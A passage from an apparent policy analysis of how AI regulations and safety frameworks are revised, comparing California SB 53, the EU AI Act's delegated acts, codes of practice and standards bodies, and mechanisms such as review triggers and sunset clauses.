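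The power to revise then belongs to whoever writes the industry's standards. A new method also needs time to become widely recognised, so auditors may be slow to adopt the tests that suit the newest agents. The law partly makes up for this by requiring every audit report to describe its limitations, including matters the auditor didn't assess and gaps in the evidence. The agency can also adopt regulations through the state's normal rulemaking procedure, so it can step in if the industry's standards are weak.

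#### The objection about fragmentation

The industry group TechNet opposed SB 813 because other states were developing similar but different schemes. It named a proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut, and warned that developers might face technically incompatible sets of "best practices". Making standards easier to revise could worsen this problem, since states that start with the same form can end up with different ones if each updates it separately.

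The signed law reduces the problem by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing frameworks where practicable and to accept audits a company has already had done for a similar purpose. A shared list of categories would reduce it further. California, New York and Illinois could each keep their own reporting trigger while one body maintained the list used on all three states' forms. But each state would give up some control, and if all three had to agree, the slowest could delay the others.

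### What the EU can change without a new law

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more power to update technical details than the three state laws give their agencies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can change this threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three. The Commission can update the lists of technical documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep in the same way.

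The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that more efficient training could put riskier models below California's compute threshold, but changing the threshold would require a new statute. The European Commission can revise some provisions by delegated act, but not the definition of a serious incident, so fixing a problem in that definition like the one in SB 53's reporting trigger would still require the full legislative process.

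The EU's code of practice can change without legislation. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for encouraging and facilitating reviews. Because the code is voluntary, a company that dislikes a stricter edition could decline to sign it and show another way that it complies with the Act. The first edition was late. The Act called for codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published this one on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

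Harmonised standards have taken much longer. A company that follows these European standards is presumed to comply with the Act. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish the AI standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Roberts and Ziosi report that CEN and CENELEC will adopt some ISO and IEC standards directly, but that others were inadequate for the Act's purposes.

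Such a delay is especially harmful because the law depends on the standards in practice. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". This gives the EU a second body that can revise the rules when the standards bodies are too slow, though the Commission would then need the technical expertise it had hoped to get from them.

### When easy revision weakens a standard

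Any procedure that makes it easy to add a requirement can also make it easy to remove one. Developers' own frameworks are the easiest standards to revise, and several have become weaker in places:

- In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change publicly. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework.
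- In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later it released the first model to which it applied the standard.
- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors continued.

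Each company gave reasons, and some of the changes may have been sensible, because a commitment made in 2023 can turn out to be impractical or aimed at the wrong danger. But both companies decided for themselves whether to relax their promises while they were competing to release models.

Slower procedures don't reliably prevent weakening either. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly independent audit of large developers, with the results going to the Attorney General. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists SB 53 among several California AI bills that once contained an audit requirement. None had become law with that requirement by July 2026. NHTSA's 2025 amendment also reduced the number of crashes that companies must report.

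Opponents of a bill or regulation can usually see the change coming and respond, but SB 53 lets a large developer wait up to 30 days after materially changing its framework to publish the new version and a justification. The publication requirement makes it hard to weaken a framework secretly, but a developer could apparently release a model under the new terms before publishing the change and the reasons for it.

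Lawmakers could require notice before a change takes effect. They could also make a developer apply its old framework to any model it has already begun testing. That would have prevented OpenAI from publishing its clarification about GPT-5.3-Codex together with the model that benefited from it. A developer should still be able to tighten its safeguards immediately.

A regulator could use the same asymmetry for reporting forms, with a short procedure for adding fields and a longer one for removing them. But the forms would grow and keep useless questions. If a form named a saturated test such as FrontierMath Tier 4, the regulator might have to wait a year to remove it. A reasonable exception would let the regulator replace a requirement quickly if it published evidence that the replacement was at least as demanding.

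### Calendar reviews, sunset clauses and triggers

Even a body with the right powers might not use them, so many laws specify when a review must take place. A calendar review happens on fixed dates. A sunset clause makes a rule expire unless somebody renews it. An event trigger starts a review after an event such as a serious incident or a model passing a capability threshold.

The formula for the average age of a standard also gives the average wait between a new kind of event and the first edition that can take account of it. After an event at a random time, the next chance to change the content comes T/2 months later on average, and publication takes another L months. If an agency settles its yearly form on 1 October and publishes it on 1 January, it could include the lessons of the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in in the January 2027 edition, less than six months later. Anthropic's visa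 applications became public in October 2026, just too late for that edition, so the form could not take account of them until January 2028.

An event trigger removes most of the average wait of T/2 for the next scheduled review. If the agency started drafting as soon as it learned of the visa applications, it could publish a new category about three months later. An ISO committee would benefit much less from the same trigger, because it would still need up to 27 months for drafting.

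Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and carry out further reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily, such as a system's configuration.

An event trigger can have the same blind spot as the standard it is supposed to update. If California reviewed its definitions after every "critical safety incident", the Hugging Face break-in would not have started a review, because officials had decided that it didn't meet the definition. The trigger for a review therefore needs to be wider than the trigger for a report. An agency could start one when:

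- an incident becomes public that nobody had to report, but that the agency would have wanted to know about;
- reporters choose "other" in more than, say, a tenth of at least 50 reports;
- leading models come close to the maximum score on a test that the form names.

The second condition has a minimum number because one unusual answer among ten reports would otherwise be enough to start a review.

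Sunset clauses put the most pressure on legislators, but they also give power to anyone who can block a renewal. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about threats. Despite broad support, it expired on 30 September 2025 during a dispute over the federal budget, and Congress revived it only temporarily in November. If a duty to report AI incidents lapsed in the same way, incidents during the lapse might never be recorded.

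A sunset clause is safer for a single field than for a whole reporting duty. A standard could require model cards to report a score on a named test for two years, then drop the test unless the regulator renewed it, while keeping the broader question that the test was meant to answer.

The EU uses a milder version for the Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act, which last five years and then renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. This gives legislators a regular chance to take the powers back, but the powers don't lapse if legislators do nothing.
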